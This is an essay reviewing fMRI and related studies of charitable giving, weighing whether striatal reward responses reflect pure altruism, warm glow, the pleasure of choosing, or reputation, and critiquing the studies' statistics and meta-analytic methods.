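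Refusals also cause a more basic problem, because the team measured the effect of having a decision to make rather than the effect of giving. NIH, which partly funded the work, quotes Harbaugh in *Brain Imaging Reveals Joys of Giving* (2007) as saying that people have even more brain activation when they give voluntarily. But the voluntary trials include all the offers the women turned down, which were more than half of the costly ones, as well as offers of free money for the woman herself.

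There is good evidence that people value making decisions. They often prefer an item they chose freely to an identical one they had to take. Niv, Langdon and Radulescu, in *A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia*, discuss evidence that the reason may be stronger reward learning in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum. People also prefer cues that signal a coming choice to cues that signal none, and the ventral striatum is more active while they wait for the choice. Earlier experiments had found that these areas respond more to rewards people earn by their own actions, and Harbaugh's team regarded their result as extending that work to charity. Two years later, Mayr and colleagues wrote that the extra activity might be an instance of a general "free to choose" effect.

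Separating the two explanations requires trials on which people choose without giving. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Comparison | If giving produces the extra response | If choosing produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a gift, against the same transfer as a tax | Larger response | Larger response |
| Refusing a gift, against a trial with no transfer | No larger response | Larger response |
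| Choosing one of two private gains, against simply receiving it | No larger response | Larger response |
| Voluntary minus compulsory, as the gift gets bigger | Gap widens | Gap stays about the same |

The first comparison cannot distinguish between the explanations. It is also hard to interpret because people accept the offers they like best. The accepted gifts would need to be matched with compulsory transfers of the same amounts, which an experimenter could do by having the computer impose on each woman, in a later session, the transfers she had accepted earlier.

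The 2007 experiment included some of the trials needed for the third comparison, because the women's own gains also came in voluntary and compulsory versions, but the paper gives no separate brain results for them. After accounting for payoffs, the women's satisfaction ratings showed a clear preference for voluntary trials on the costly transfers (*p* < 0.001) but only a borderline one across all transfers (*p* = 0.065). That could mean that the women enjoyed giving in particular. However, women are also most likely to want to refuse the costly transfers, so the freedom to choose matters most there.

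Mayr and colleagues called the last comparison in the table a more rigorous test. If the warm glow increases with the size of the gift, the signal should rise faster with the food bank's gain on voluntary trials than on compulsory ones. They could not show this reliably in the 2007 data. They suggest that they may have missed the effect because they tested only 19 people, or that a small gift may be enough for people to feel they have done their part. The second explanation is plausible, but accepting it means giving up one of the few predictions that would distinguish a warm glow from the pleasure of choosing.

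A later scanner study, *Neural asymmetry in aligning with generous versus selfish descriptive norms* (2024), found that the right ventral striatum was more active when people gave more than they usually did. But the cluster was two voxels and appeared at a lenient statistical threshold. The analysis also did not compare voluntary gifts with compulsory ones, so pleasure at the charity's larger gain would explain the activity just as well as a glow from giving.

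*Neural Responses to Mandatory and Voluntary Donation Impact Charitable Giving Decisions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) varied both the size of donations and whether they were compulsory, but it used electroencephalography, which cannot isolate activity in the striatum. Nobody appears to have made all four comparisons in a single scanner experiment.

Evren and Minardi's account also makes the separation harder, because it treats the freedom to keep the money as part of the warm glow. But a woman who refuses has given nothing and should feel no glow, so the second comparison is useful under their definition too. Mayr and colleagues point out that the secrecy of the choices may also have weakened any glow, because real charities often thank their donors in public.

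### Does the response change with age?

The Oregon group built its later work on the compulsory trials because they avoid the problem of choice. The researchers subtracted the response to a person's own gains from the response to a charity's gains and used the difference as a measure of pure altruism. In *A general benevolence dimension that links neural, psychological, economic, and life-span data*, Hubbard, Harbaugh and colleagues (2016) compared this measure with how often people actually gave and with questionnaires on agreeableness, empathic concern, taking other people's point of view, and the adjectives people apply to themselves.

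The 80 participants were men and women aged 18 to 67 with similar work and life experiences, according to the university's own account, *UO team finds signs of pure altruism in the brain*. Hubbard and colleagues found that the three kinds of measure were correlated, and they attributed this to a single underlying trait, which they named general benevolence and which rose with age. Participants over 45 had a stronger response to the charity's gains relative to their own gains, gave more and scored higher on the questionnaires than those under 45. Religious people scored somewhat higher, while gender, political orientation and income made no difference.

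Finding one common factor is weaker evidence for a single trait than it may appear. Suppose the correlations between three measures are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A common factor that correlates 0.82 with the first measure, 0.61 with the second and 0.49 with the third reproduces them, since 0.82 × 0.61 ≈ 0.5, 0.82 × 0.49 ≈ 0.4 and 0.61 × 0.49 ≈ 0.3. A single factor can be fitted this way to almost any three positive correlations, so a good fit across three domains does not test whether benevolence is one thing or several. The evidence for a single trait depends on how strong the correlations are. Böckler and colleagues (2016) applied factor analysis to the most widely used measures of helpful behaviour and expected several components with different motives behind them, from pure altruism to strategy and the wish to follow norms.

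The brain measure could also rise with age either because older people care more about the charity or because they care less about an extra $20 for themselves. Income did not predict benevolence, but people in their sixties may have savings that their incomes do not reflect. Age also weakens the blood-vessel responses on which the BOLD signal depends, but this is unlikely to explain the rise, because a weaker signal would shrink the difference between the two responses without reversing its sign.

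In an article for The Conversation, *Do people become more selfless as they age?*, Mayr writes that fewer than 25% of participants up to age 35 responded more to the charity's gains than to their own, compared with about 75% of those aged 55 and over. If the 80 participants were spread evenly across the age range, the older group contained about 20 people. In a group that size, an observed share of 75% is compatible with a true share of about 53% to 89%.

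The study compared people of different ages at one time, so it cannot show that anyone became more altruistic with age. People born in the 1950s may always have been more generous than people born in the 1990s. Mayr acknowledges this in the article and calls for studies that follow people from more varied backgrounds over time. *Increases in prosociality across adulthood* (2024), a review Mayr co-wrote, still describes the motives behind the age differences as largely unknown, but concludes that genuine concern for others appears to drive the difference in donations.

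### Can people practise pure altruism?

Karns, Moore and Mayr (2017), in *The Cultivation of Pure Altruism via Gratitude*, tried to raise the brain measure by experiment. They scanned young women twice, about 19 days apart. After the first scan, they randomly assigned the women to two groups and asked them all to write in a journal for at least ten minutes every evening. They asked the gratitude group to write about things and people they were grateful for, and the other group to write neutral descriptions, such as of their daily routine or a stranger they had seen. Three women dropped out of the gratitude group before the second scan, leaving 16 in that group and 17 in the other. Neither the women nor the staff who met them knew what the experiment was testing.

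The scanner task was similar to the one from 2007. The women started with $20 and watched transfers of up to $15 to themselves or a local food bank. Four fifths of the trials were compulsory, because the team mainly wanted to compare each woman's brain response to the food bank's gains with her response to her own. They measured the difference in seven regions chosen in advance, three in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex plus the accumbens and the caudate on each side.

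At the first scan, women who scored higher on a gratitude questionnaire had a somewhat larger difference in the prefrontal regions, with correlations of 0.29, 0.30 and 0.37. Karns and colleagues call these associations robust, but they used one-sided tests. With 33 people, a correlation must exceed about 0.34 to pass the usual two-sided test, so only the 0.37 correlation passes. The relation was stronger (*r* = 0.62) when they combined gratitude with altruistic values and satisfaction with compulsory costly transfers.

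After the journals, the difference in the prefrontal cortex had changed in favour of the gratitude group (*t* = 2.73 with 29 degrees of freedom). Across the three prefrontal regions, the gratitude group's average rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while the neutral group's fell from 1.02 to −0.56. The fall in the women who wrote neutral journals therefore accounts for more than nine tenths of the gap between the groups' changes. That fall could be a return to normal after an unusually high first reading, or boredom with the task that gratitude somehow prevented. It is hard to interpret as practice increasing pure altruism.

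The accumbens showed no consistent change, and no voxel in the whole-brain search passed the corrected threshold. Average gratitude scores hardly moved in either group, though the journal seems to have helped women who started with low scores. The share of costly gifts accepted went from 58.5% before the journals to 57.3% after in the gratitude group, and from 56.7% to 57.2% in the neutral group. Women in the gratitude group became slightly more satisfied with the food bank's gains, but also with their own, and both effects only just passed one-sided tests. Karns and colleagues say a larger sample would give a more accurate estimate.

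Their data also allow a comparison of brain scans with self-reports. Women's stated satisfaction with compulsory costly transfers correlated 0.81 with the share of costly gifts they accepted. The brain measure in the 2007 experiment, which was meant to reveal motives that people might hide, correlated 0.52 with giving. The two figures come from different experiments with small samples, but the women's own ratings were at least as strongly correlated with giving as the brain measure was.

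Results from the Oregon studies also conflict on how common "neural altruists" are among the young. The women in the gratitude experiment were 21 on average, and Mayr's figures suggest that fewer than one in four people that age respond more to a charity's gains than to their own. Yet at the first scan, before the journaling began, the average response in both groups was larger for the food bank's gains than for their own in all seven regions.

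## What else can raise or remove the reward response to giving?

The Oregon experiments compared gifts with taxes. Other teams have kept the gift much the same and changed the circumstances, for example by adding an audience, telling donors what others gave, or cancelling some gifts after people had chosen them. The effects of these changes should differ depending on whether people give out of pure altruism, for the warm glow or for a good reputation.

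### Giving money and earning it

Before the Oregon group published its first scans, Moll, Krueger and colleagues (2006) scanned 19 people as they anonymously accepted or rejected offers involving real charities (*Human Fronto-Mesolimbic Networks Guide Decisions about Charitable Donation*). The 64 charities worked on causes such as children's rights, abortion, euthanasia and nuclear power, so participants could support some and oppose others. Each charity appeared twice, paired at random with one of four offers.

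| Offer | If the person accepts | If the person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Person gains $2, charity gets nothing | Earning | Not analysed |
| Person gains nothing, charity gets $5 | Free donation | Free opposition |
| Person loses $2, charity gets $5 | Costly donation | Not analysed |
| Person gains $2, charity gets $5 | Not analysed | Costly opposition |

A participant who cared only about money would have left with $128. The 19 participants gave up $51 on average, or about 25 choices at $2 each.

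Moll and colleagues found that the striatum and the midbrain area that supplies it with dopamine were more active than during rest both when people took $2 for themselves and when they sent a charity $5 at no cost to themselves. In a direct comparison, the ventral striatum and the neighbouring septal region responded more to donating than to earning. The researchers say the overlap between giving and earning is compatible with a warm glow. It is equally compatible with pure altruism, because with every accepted gift, a charity that the participant was willing to support also received $5.

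Another region, the subgenual area, responded to donations rather than earnings. It lies at the back of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and earlier scans had found it active when people looked at their own babies or romantic partners. Moll and colleagues suggest that people become attached to causes through the same system that attaches them to each other. This is a reverse inference, because they inferred attachment from brain activity and did not measure how attached the participants felt.

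Differences between the trials may also help explain why giving produced the larger striatal response. A free donation gave the charity $5, while an earning trial gave the participant only $2, so anyone who valued a dollar for the charity at more than 40 cents of their own would have preferred the donation. The donations went only to charities the participant had agreed to support, while the earning trials involved all kinds of charities, including ones the participant disliked. Hardly anyone would need to think about whether to accept the $2 in an earning trial.

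The statistical threshold was lenient. For regions chosen in advance, the team reported any cluster larger than 70 cubic millimetres at an uncorrected *p* < 0.005. The scanner recorded voxels of about 42 cubic millimetres, so a cluster of roughly two voxels could qualify. Activity in the ventral striatum and septal region was higher in people who made costly donations more often (*r* = 0.58), but with 19 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.82.

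### How much the donor values the cause

A later experiment looked for brain activity that tracked how much a gift was worth to the person giving it. Twenty-two women each received $100 and saw 75 charities twice. One time the woman chose how much of the $100 to give, and the other time the computer told her to give a random amount between $0 and $100. At the end, the researchers drew one trial and carried it out, matching her gift dollar for dollar.

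They used the size of each free gift as a measure of value. If giving *d* dollars to a charity is worth θ ln *d* dollars to the donor, where θ depends on how much she likes the charity, then the last dollar she gives is worth θ/*d* dollars to her. Her best gift is the one at which that dollar is worth exactly $1, so *d* = θ. A woman who gives $40 to one charity and $10 to another therefore has a θ four times as high for the first. Matching doesn't change this, because ln 2*d* differs from ln *d* only by a constant.

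On the free trials, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the size of the gift, and no other region passed the corrected threshold. The area overlapped one where the same group had found that activity tracked the value people placed on snacks and other simple rewards. On the forced trials, no region's activity tracked the value of the charity, but the two kinds of trial did not differ significantly when compared directly. The data therefore don't show that the region tracks value only when people have a choice.

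The striatum responded differently. It was more active on free trials than on forced ones, as in the 2007 food-bank experiment, but its activity did not vary with the value of the gift or differ between women who gave readily and women who did not.

The difference between free and forced trials is also a poor test of warm glow, because a random amount is almost never the amount the donor would have picked. For a donor with θ = 20, choosing to give $20 has a utility of 20 ln 20 − 20, or 39.9, while having to give $50 has a utility of 28.2. A pure altruist who took no pleasure in choosing would still prefer the free trials, because they let her give the amount she wants.

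The striatum may have predicted generosity in the two earlier experiments but not here because, as the researchers point out, their participants never had a chance to earn money during the task. The Oregon measure was a difference between two responses, so a woman could score high on it by caring little about money for herself. This explanation fits a 2020 study of adolescents by Spaans and colleagues, in which participants whose accumbens responded more to their own winnings donated less (*r* = −0.175), while the response to the charity's winnings alone did not significantly predict donations (*r* = 0.10). Both correlations are small, but they suggest that some of the link between brain activity and generosity in these studies comes from differences in how much people enjoy getting money themselves.

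The 22 women's scans also give a clue to where the value signal comes from. During donation decisions, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was more closely linked with activity in the right anterior insula and the posterior superior temporal cortex than when other participants decided how much to pay for snacks. Researchers associate the posterior superior temporal cortex, towards the back of the temporal lobe, with attending to other people's points of view. Women who gave more than others to equally deserving charities also had a larger difference between free and forced trials in this temporal area. Feeling for other people and thinking about their situation may therefore both help to set the value of a gift, though correlated activity cannot show which region influences which. In *Decoding the Charitable Brain*, a commentary on a different experiment, Era, Fusaro and Gallo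 (2017) also treat empathy and perspective-taking as separate contributors to giving.

The review *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism* reports similar results across a larger set of scans. It finds that many brain regions are active during altruistic choices, that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex follows the value of the options, and that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex is more active when people override a selfish impulse.

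### Being watched

Participants in all the donation experiments described so far were promised anonymity, so those experiments couldn't measure the effect of wanting other people's approval. Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2009) measured it in *Processing of the Incentive for Social Approval in the Ventral Striatum* by adding an audience. They asked people to decide, for each of 78 real charities, whether to donate ¥500 (about $5) or keep it. Each person made every decision twice, once with two observers shown on the screen and once with two empty chairs. Half of the participants began with the observers and half without.

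The observers were actors on a recording, but the participants had met at least one of them and believed that both were watching live from the next room. The participants also knew how important other people considered each charity, because the experimenters had listed the charities in order of importance. The analysis covered 23 of the 29 people scanned. The team excluded five who had almost always made the same choice and one who did not believe the story about the observers.

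The design has a useful property if activity in a brain region tracks the value of the option the person is about to take. Let *w* be any satisfaction from giving in private, *a* the value of being seen to give, and *s* the discomfort of being seen to keep the money.

| Choice | Watched | Unwatched |
|---|---|---|
| Donate | *w* + *a* | *w* |
| Keep ¥500 | ¥500 − *s* | ¥500 |

The value of donating in public plus that of keeping the money in private, minus the values of donating in private and keeping the money in public, equals *a* + *s*. The private satisfaction and the ¥500 cancel out, so only the audience's effect remains.

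People donated more often when they thought someone was watching. As predicted, activity in the ventral striatum was particularly high in the seconds before people chose to donate in public or to keep the money in private. Kim and Sul (2026), in the short review *How helping others helps us*, summarise the result as observers strengthening the striatal response to giving. That is accurate, but it omits the high response before people kept the money in private, which does not support the idea that the striatum responds specially to generosity.

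The result is more convincing because public gifts went, on average, to causes that the givers cared less about, since being watched led people to support charities they would otherwise have refused. If the striatum's response depended only on concern for the cause, it should have been weaker for public gifts than for private ones.

The experiment doesn't show whether people wanted approval for its own sake or for what it might bring. The experimenters had told participants that they would do other tasks with the observers after the scan, so a good impression might have been useful. The result also doesn't rule out a warm glow, because the design cancels it out.

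### What other people give

Information about other donors can influence giving even without an audience. In *Neural asymmetry in aligning with generous versus selfish descriptive norms*, 50 volunteers divided €50 between themselves and a charity in each of 120 trials. In some trials they were told that other people had given that charity a generous average of €32.50 to €42.50. In others the stated average was €7.50 to €17.50, and in the rest they saw no figure.

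| What the screen said about others | Average gift |
|---|---|
| They gave a lot | €29.36 |
| No figure | €25.66 |
| They gave little | €22.54 |

People moved their gifts between a quarter and a third of the way towards the stated average of others' gifts. Some of this may have been inertia, because the cursor for entering a gift started at that average, or at €25 when no average was given.

When the screen showed no figure, people who donated more had more activity in the right ventral striatum (a rank correlation of 0.311). People who raised their gifts more after hearing about generous donors had a larger rise in activity there (0.308). The team interprets the second result as a "warm glow of herding", an extra reward for giving along with others.

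The evidence for this extra reward is weak. The reported *p*-values of 0.014 and 0.015 are one-sided, so the two-sided values are about 0.03. The matching correlation on the left side of the brain, 0.275, would just miss the usual two-sided threshold. If the striatum simply tracks gift size, people who gave more in the generous condition would show more activity there even if they took no pleasure in conforming. In a trial-by-trial analysis of each person, striatal activity did not rise as people gave more than usual in response to a generous norm.

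The selfish norm gave the opposite pattern. Trial by trial, activity in the ventral striatum fell on both sides as people gave less than usual, but people who followed the norm more closely did not differ from the others in striatal activity. The right-side effect disappeared when the team defined the region by anatomy instead of taking its location from earlier studies. The trial-by-trial data suggest that giving less than usual under a selfish norm may dampen the striatal response, but they don't show that giving more than usual under a generous norm strengthens it.

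The number of other donors may also matter. The review *Neural Foundations Supporting Prosocial Behaviors* describes an experiment using scalp recordings in which an early voltage peak, the P2, was larger when people's decisions agreed with a large group of online donors than when they agreed with a small one. This difference may reflect attention to the larger group, since the P2 does not measure activity in the reward regions.

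### Gifts that fall through

Warm glow, the enjoyment of giving itself, is easier to separate from concern for the charity after the donation is made. By then the act of giving is over, but a donor who cares about the charity still wants to know whether the money arrived.

Katarina Kuss and colleagues (2013) used this difference in *A reward prediction error for charitable donations reveals outcome orientation of donators*. Thirty-three people made choices that affected both their own earnings and a charity's, and the experimenters then discarded some of the chosen outcomes. Because people could not be sure that a choice would take effect, learning that a gift would or would not go ahead produced a prediction error.

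The signal in the nucleus accumbens tracked the prediction error for people's own payoffs. In people willing to donate, it also tracked the prediction error for the charity's payoffs.

This is some of the best evidence that people who give care about what the charity receives, since the response came after they had chosen. A supporter of the warm-glow explanation could reply that the satisfaction is provisional and disappears if the gift doesn't go through. That is reasonable, as few people would feel proud of a cheque that bounced. But it makes the glow depend on the charity getting the money, which brings the explanation close to the altruism it was supposed to replace.

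### Empathy and the kind of help

Some experiments have found no striatal response to charity, or have found one only in certain people. In a 2018 study by Spaans and colleagues, 31 young adults rated a €4 win for their charity almost as enjoyable as a €4 win for themselves (6.00 versus 6.13 on a seven-point scale). But their average accumbens activity was no higher when only the charity won than when neither won.

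A lack of positive surprise doesn't explain the missing response, because €4 was more than the €1.29 the charity received on an average trial. Disappointment over missing out on money isn't enough to explain it either, because participants also received nothing in the comparison trials. They may still have minded more when only the charity won than when nobody did. The ratings may also have been too generous, because participants may have thought that a decent person ought to enjoy a charity's success.

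The response to the charity's wins was stronger in people who scored higher on empathic concern, a questionnaire measure of sympathy for people in difficulty (*r* = 0.44, 95% confidence interval about 0.10 to 0.69). Empathic concern did not predict the response to people's own wins. A separate measure of how readily people take another person's point of view predicted neither response.

More empathic people also donated more of the 600 coins they could share after the scan (*r* = 0.54). But the accumbens response to the charity's wins did not predict the size of the donation, as it should have if empathy made people generous by making the charity's gains more rewarding. The study could have missed a modest correlation, because with 31 people a correlation below about 0.36 is not significant. These results link the accumbens response more clearly to empathy than to giving.

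A smaller study by Vanova, Aldridge‐Waddon and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Reward Processing*, weakly supports the same conclusion. Among 19 people who completed the questionnaires, those who said they enjoyed kind and helpful interactions had more activity in the putamen, part of the upper striatum, while waiting for a social reward (a short video of a cartoon figure socialising) than while waiting for a neutral scene. The rewards were hypothetical, and nobody gave anything away.

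Donors can care a great deal about the kind of help a charity gives without any matching change in the ventral striatum. Vickers, Seidler and colleagues (2023), in *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes*, tested the idea that people evolved to act quickly when a helpless infant is in danger. Their 48 charity descriptions varied in whether the charity helped babies and young children or adults, how urgent the help was, and whether it sounded more like nurturing or a heroic rescue. Participants earned between five and nine tokens at a time and could donate any number of them. They gave 69% of their tokens to charities that helped the young and 56% to those that helped adults. The preference for the young grew with urgency only when the help was nurturing.

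For each of the 29 people scanned, the team calculated how closely their gifts followed this pattern. People who followed it more closely had more activity in areas involved in planning and making movements while they read about the charities. Some of the same areas were active when they imagined reaching for an object and pulling it towards them. Activity in the ventral striatum did not vary with how closely people followed the pattern.

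The ventral striatum was more active during the task than during rest, which Vickers and colleagues regard as consistent with a warm glow. This is very weak evidence, because participants were also receiving tokens, and that alone should have activated the striatum. The null result is not strong evidence against a glow either, because it concerns differences between people in a specific preference, not whether the striatum responds when someone gives.

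### Giving and mood

If giving is rewarding, it should make people feel better. Soyoung Park and colleagues (2017) looked for a connection between mood and the striatum in *A neural link between generosity and happiness*. They promised participants money over the next four weeks. One group publicly pledged to spend it on others, and a second group publicly pledged to spend it on themselves.

The first group then made more generous choices than the control group in a separate task in the scanner and reported a larger increase in happiness. During generous choices, its members also had more activity in the temporo-parietal junction, an area near the back of the brain that researchers associate with considering other people's perspectives. The connection between this area and the ventral striatum also differed between the groups, and striatal activity during generous choices was related to the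 change in happiness.

Because the team controlled who made which pledge, the pledge probably caused the differences in generosity and mood. But the link between the striatum and happiness is only a correlation. People who were already cheering up for some other reason might have found generous choices more rewarding. The pledge was also public, so some of the happiness may have come from making a good impression or doing what the experimenters seemed to want.

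Kim and Sul propose that the reward response starts a cycle in which helping lifts people's mood and a better mood leads them to help more. They think this is most likely when people help voluntarily and can see that the help works. They caution that most of the scanning evidence is correlational and that the evidence connecting the reward response to lasting benefits is indirect. Helping may not improve people's mood in some cases, such as when they help mainly to relieve their own distress.

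### What each motive predicts

The table sets out how each influence should change the reward response under the three accounts, taken in their simplest forms.

| Influence | Pure altruism | Warm glow | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charity gains without the person doing anything | Response | No response | No response |
| A chosen gift later falls through | Response falls | No change, if choosing to give is enough | No change, if others saw the choice |
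| The person can choose the amount | Larger response | Larger response | Larger response, if others can see |
| Someone is watching | No change | No change | Larger for giving, smaller for keeping |
| Other people have given generously | Smaller response, because the charity needs the money less | No change | Larger for matching them, if others can see |
| The person is more empathic | Larger response | Possibly larger | No change |

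Adding an audience is the clearest test of the reputation account, and Izuma's team found the pattern that account predicts. The best test of altruism is the response to cancelled gifts, and the result supports altruism, at least among people who were willing to donate. Altruism should also produce a reward response when a charity gains money through no action of the person's own, but the evidence for this is mixed.

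Free choice is a poor test because all three accounts can predict a larger response when people give voluntarily. Empathy is not much better for distinguishing altruism from warm glow, since a sympathetic person may both care more about the charity's work and feel better about contributing to it.

The 50 volunteers gave more when other donors had given a lot, which none of the simple accounts explains well. Pure altruists should give less in that case. The volunteers may have taken the high average as a sign that the charity was good, which a pure altruist would care about. They may also have wanted to be the sort of person who does their share, although no other donor would know. Reputation can explain the result only if people bring habits from public life into the scanner or worry about what the experimenters think.

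The boundary between warm glow and reputation is also unclear. Economists who define "warm glow" broadly could count the pleasure of approval as part of it, and Izuma's audience experiment would then support warm glow too. If the term covers only the pleasure people take in giving even if nobody ever finds out, the experiment has no bearing on it.

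## Do the findings hold when many studies are pooled?

Most of the experiments described so far scanned fewer than 40 people, and their results often conflict. A meta-analysis combines many studies so that chance differences between small samples tend to cancel out, but the meta-analyses of cooperation and giving conflict too. One found extra activity in the nucleus accumbens when people gave, whether or not they could expect anything in return. Another, published the same year, found no overlap between the regions active in helping others and those active in receiving rewards. Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of data the researchers combined.

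### Whole maps and reported peaks

An fMRI contrast produces a statistical map, with one statistic for every voxel in the brain. Journal articles usually list only the peaks, the coordinates of the strongest voxels in the clusters that passed the threshold. Researchers who want to pool studies can ask other teams for their maps or take the peaks from the articles.

With maps, they can average the results at each voxel. They first convert each study's result into an effect size, which is roughly the average difference between two conditions divided by how much that difference varies from person to person. They then take a weighted average:

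pooled effect = Σ(*w* × *g*) / Σ*w*, where *w* = 1/(*v* + τ²)

Here *g* is a study's effect size, *v* is the uncertainty in it, and τ² is how much the true effect varies from one study to another. *v* is roughly 1 divided by the number of people, so it is 0.05 for a study of 20 and 0.01 for a study of 100. If the true effect is the same in every study, τ² is zero and the larger study counts five times as much as the smaller one. If τ² is 0.05, the larger study counts only 1.7 times as much, because even a precise result from one experiment may not apply to the others.

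*Brain bases of real time social interaction*, a meta-analysis of studies of live interaction, describes pooling peaks as mapping where the activity reported in different studies converges. The most common version, activation likelihood estimation, replaces each peak with a small cloud of probability, wider for smaller studies because they locate activity less precisely. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities that each study's activity lay in a particular voxel, the chance that at least one did is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)… Researchers compare this with the result expected if the same number of peaks were scattered at random. The method therefore tests whether studies report activity in the same place, and it leaves out results that fell short of their study's threshold.

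That loss of information is serious when effects are modest. Suppose a region's true response is 0.4 standard deviations. A study of 20 people should produce a *t*-value of about 1.8 there, but it needs about 3.6 to pass an uncorrected threshold of *p* < 0.001, so only about one such study in 15 would report a peak. If 15 teams shared their maps, the pooled sample would be 300 people and the expected *t*-value about 6.9, assuming the effect was the same in all the studies.

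The effects measured at peaks are also inflated. In a study of 20 people, a voxel can pass that threshold only if its measured effect is at least 0.8 standard deviations, twice the true effect in this example.

### Giving with and without a return

*A comparative fMRI meta-analysis of altruistic and strategic decisions to give* (Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn, 2019) combined 36 studies with 1,150 participants, mostly using whole maps of brain activity. It classed giving as altruistic when the giver could not gain materially from it and strategic when they might. The 21 altruistic studies used charity donations, payments to spare another person electric shocks, and dictator games, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. The 15 strategic studies used tasks such as the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma.

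The studies compared giving with selfish choices, a simple visual or movement task, or rest. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn scored each comparison from 1 for rest to 4 for a selfish choice and estimated how the results changed along this scale. This let them use every study, including those with no selfish comparison, to estimate the difference between generous and selfish choices, by assuming that activity changes steadily with the score. They repeated the analysis in the 24 studies that had compared generous and selfish choices directly.

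The nucleus accumbens and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were more active when people gave, whether altruistically or strategically, than when they were selfish. The cluster around the striatum covered 1,798 voxels in the altruistic studies, extending well beyond the striatum, and 659 in the strategic studies. Activity for the two kinds of giving overlapped in the left accumbens.

The pooled analysis is stronger evidence than any single experiment, partly because it is largely independent of the studies that made the idea famous. It does not include the 2002 prisoner's dilemma experiments, Moll's charity study or the Oregon group's comparison of taxes and gifts. Its result for the moment of choice also differs from those of most individual prisoner's dilemma studies, which seldom found more striatal activity when people chose to cooperate than when they chose to defect. Studies of about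 30 people could easily miss a modest difference. However, all the pooled data came from the decision phase, so the analysis does not test how people respond to learning that a partner has cooperated or that a charity has received money.

The accumbens result does not show why people gave. In many of these tasks, keeping the money pays about the same every time while the generous offer varies. People accept a generous offer only when they prefer it to keeping the money, so the offers they accept are worth more to them than the money they keep on other trials. A region that tracked the value of the chosen option would therefore be more active for generous choices even if giving brought no special pleasure. In strategic games, people also tend to cooperate when they expect their partner to, and can then expect to earn more.

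Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn's meta-analysis also does not separate warm glow from pure altruism. They use "warm glow" for any inner reward from giving, including pleasure at the other person's gain, relief from concern for them and the satisfaction of following a moral rule. Economists would count pleasure at the other person's gain as altruism.

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was less active during both altruistic and strategic giving than at rest. It counted as more active during giving than during selfish choices only because its activity fell less when people gave.

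### Does strategic giving produce more accumbens activity?

Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn also compared strategic giving with altruistic giving. The right accumbens and left caudate were more active for strategic giving, while the subgenual cingulate, which Moll's team had linked to donations, was more active for altruistic giving. The two researchers suggest that the accumbens may combine the inner reward of giving with the hope of a return.

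These differences rest on very small clusters of 13 voxels in the accumbens, 10 in the caudate and 15 in the subgenual region. The threshold was *p* < 0.005 at each voxel, which earlier tests of the software had found to be roughly equivalent to a corrected threshold of 5%. That is reasonable for finding candidate regions, but it leaves small clusters in doubt.

The studies also varied in their participants, scanners, sums of money and partners, and these differences could affect any comparison between separate groups of studies. Two large prisoner's dilemma experiments, with 164 and 93 people, supplied 43% of the participants in the strategic group, so their particular features may have influenced its results a good deal. A better test has the same people make both kinds of choice. Two earlier studies did this with the dictator game and the ultimatum game, in which the other player can reject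 the offer and leave both with nothing. The results of the two studies did not overlap.

The difference between altruistic and strategic giving was more consistent in the prefrontal cortex. Cutler and Campbell-Miklejohn measured the effect at 20 points from the back of the ventromedial area to the front. Altruistic giving had its largest effect at the back, and strategic giving had a larger effect further forward (*p* = 0.005 for the interaction).

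Missing signal near the sinuses could have distorted this comparison, because the software treats missing data as zero. If only eight of 12 studies have a signal in a voxel, and their average effect is 0.3, counting the other four as zero reduces the average to 0.2. When the researchers included only studies with data in each voxel, the difference between the two kinds of giving remained (*p* = 0.003).

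Parts of the caudate and putamen were more active when people made selfish choices in altruistic tasks than when they gave. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn suggest that these areas respond more to money a person keeps than to inner rewards. That is plausible, but a pooled analysis of 206 studies of how much people value things found that upper parts of the striatum respond to both very good and very bad options, while activity in the front of the ventral striatum mostly rises with value. The extra activity may therefore reflect how much was at stake, or the discomfort of refusing to help.

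### A meta-analysis that found no overlap

Wang, Zhang and Jia (2019), in *Separate Neural Systems Value Prosocial Behaviors and Reward*, came to the opposite conclusion. They used activation likelihood estimation to pool 19 experiments on prosocial behaviour (helping and cooperating) and, separately, 95 on reward. Reward activated the caudate and the lentiform nucleus, which includes the putamen. Prosocial behaviour activated an area around the left temporal lobe, and no region appeared in both results.

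| | Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of giving or cooperation | 36, with 1,150 people | 19, with 361 people |
| Data | Mostly whole maps | Reported peaks only |
| Contrasts admitted | Decisions to give, compared with selfish choices, simple tasks or rest, with an adjustment for which | Any whole-brain contrast that directly tested prosocial behaviour |
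| Reward studies | None pooled | 95, with 1,662 people |
| Result for the reward regions | More active for giving than for selfish choices | No overlap between prosocial behaviour and reward |

The different data explain much of the conflict. The 19 prosocial experiments had an average of 19 people each. By the calculation above, if all of them produced a true accumbens response of 0.4 standard deviations, only one or two would report a peak there, too few to show convergence. The reward analysis had five times as many experiments and more than eight times as many peaks (1,137 against 136). Winning money also tends to affect the striatum more strongly than helping someone else does. An overlap between the two results can appear only where each is significant on its own, so the weaker prosocial result limits what the analysis can find.

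Wang and colleagues included only whole-brain results, which is the right rule for this method. Including analyses of preselected regions would have filled the pool with accumbens peaks simply because many teams looked there. But the rule also excludes the analyses most likely to detect a weak response in a small structure. Pooling whole-brain maps avoids this trade-off because the maps cover every region, whatever the original team chose to report.

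Wang and colleagues place their three prosocial peaks in the insula, the temporal lobe and the superior temporal gyrus, but the peaks all lie within 9 millimetres of one another and probably belong to a single cluster. The peak labelled "insula" is 58 millimetres from the midline, near the brain's outer surface, whereas the insula lies deep inside a fold. This peak is therefore poor evidence for their suggestion that the insula may encode the less tangible benefits of prosocial behaviour.

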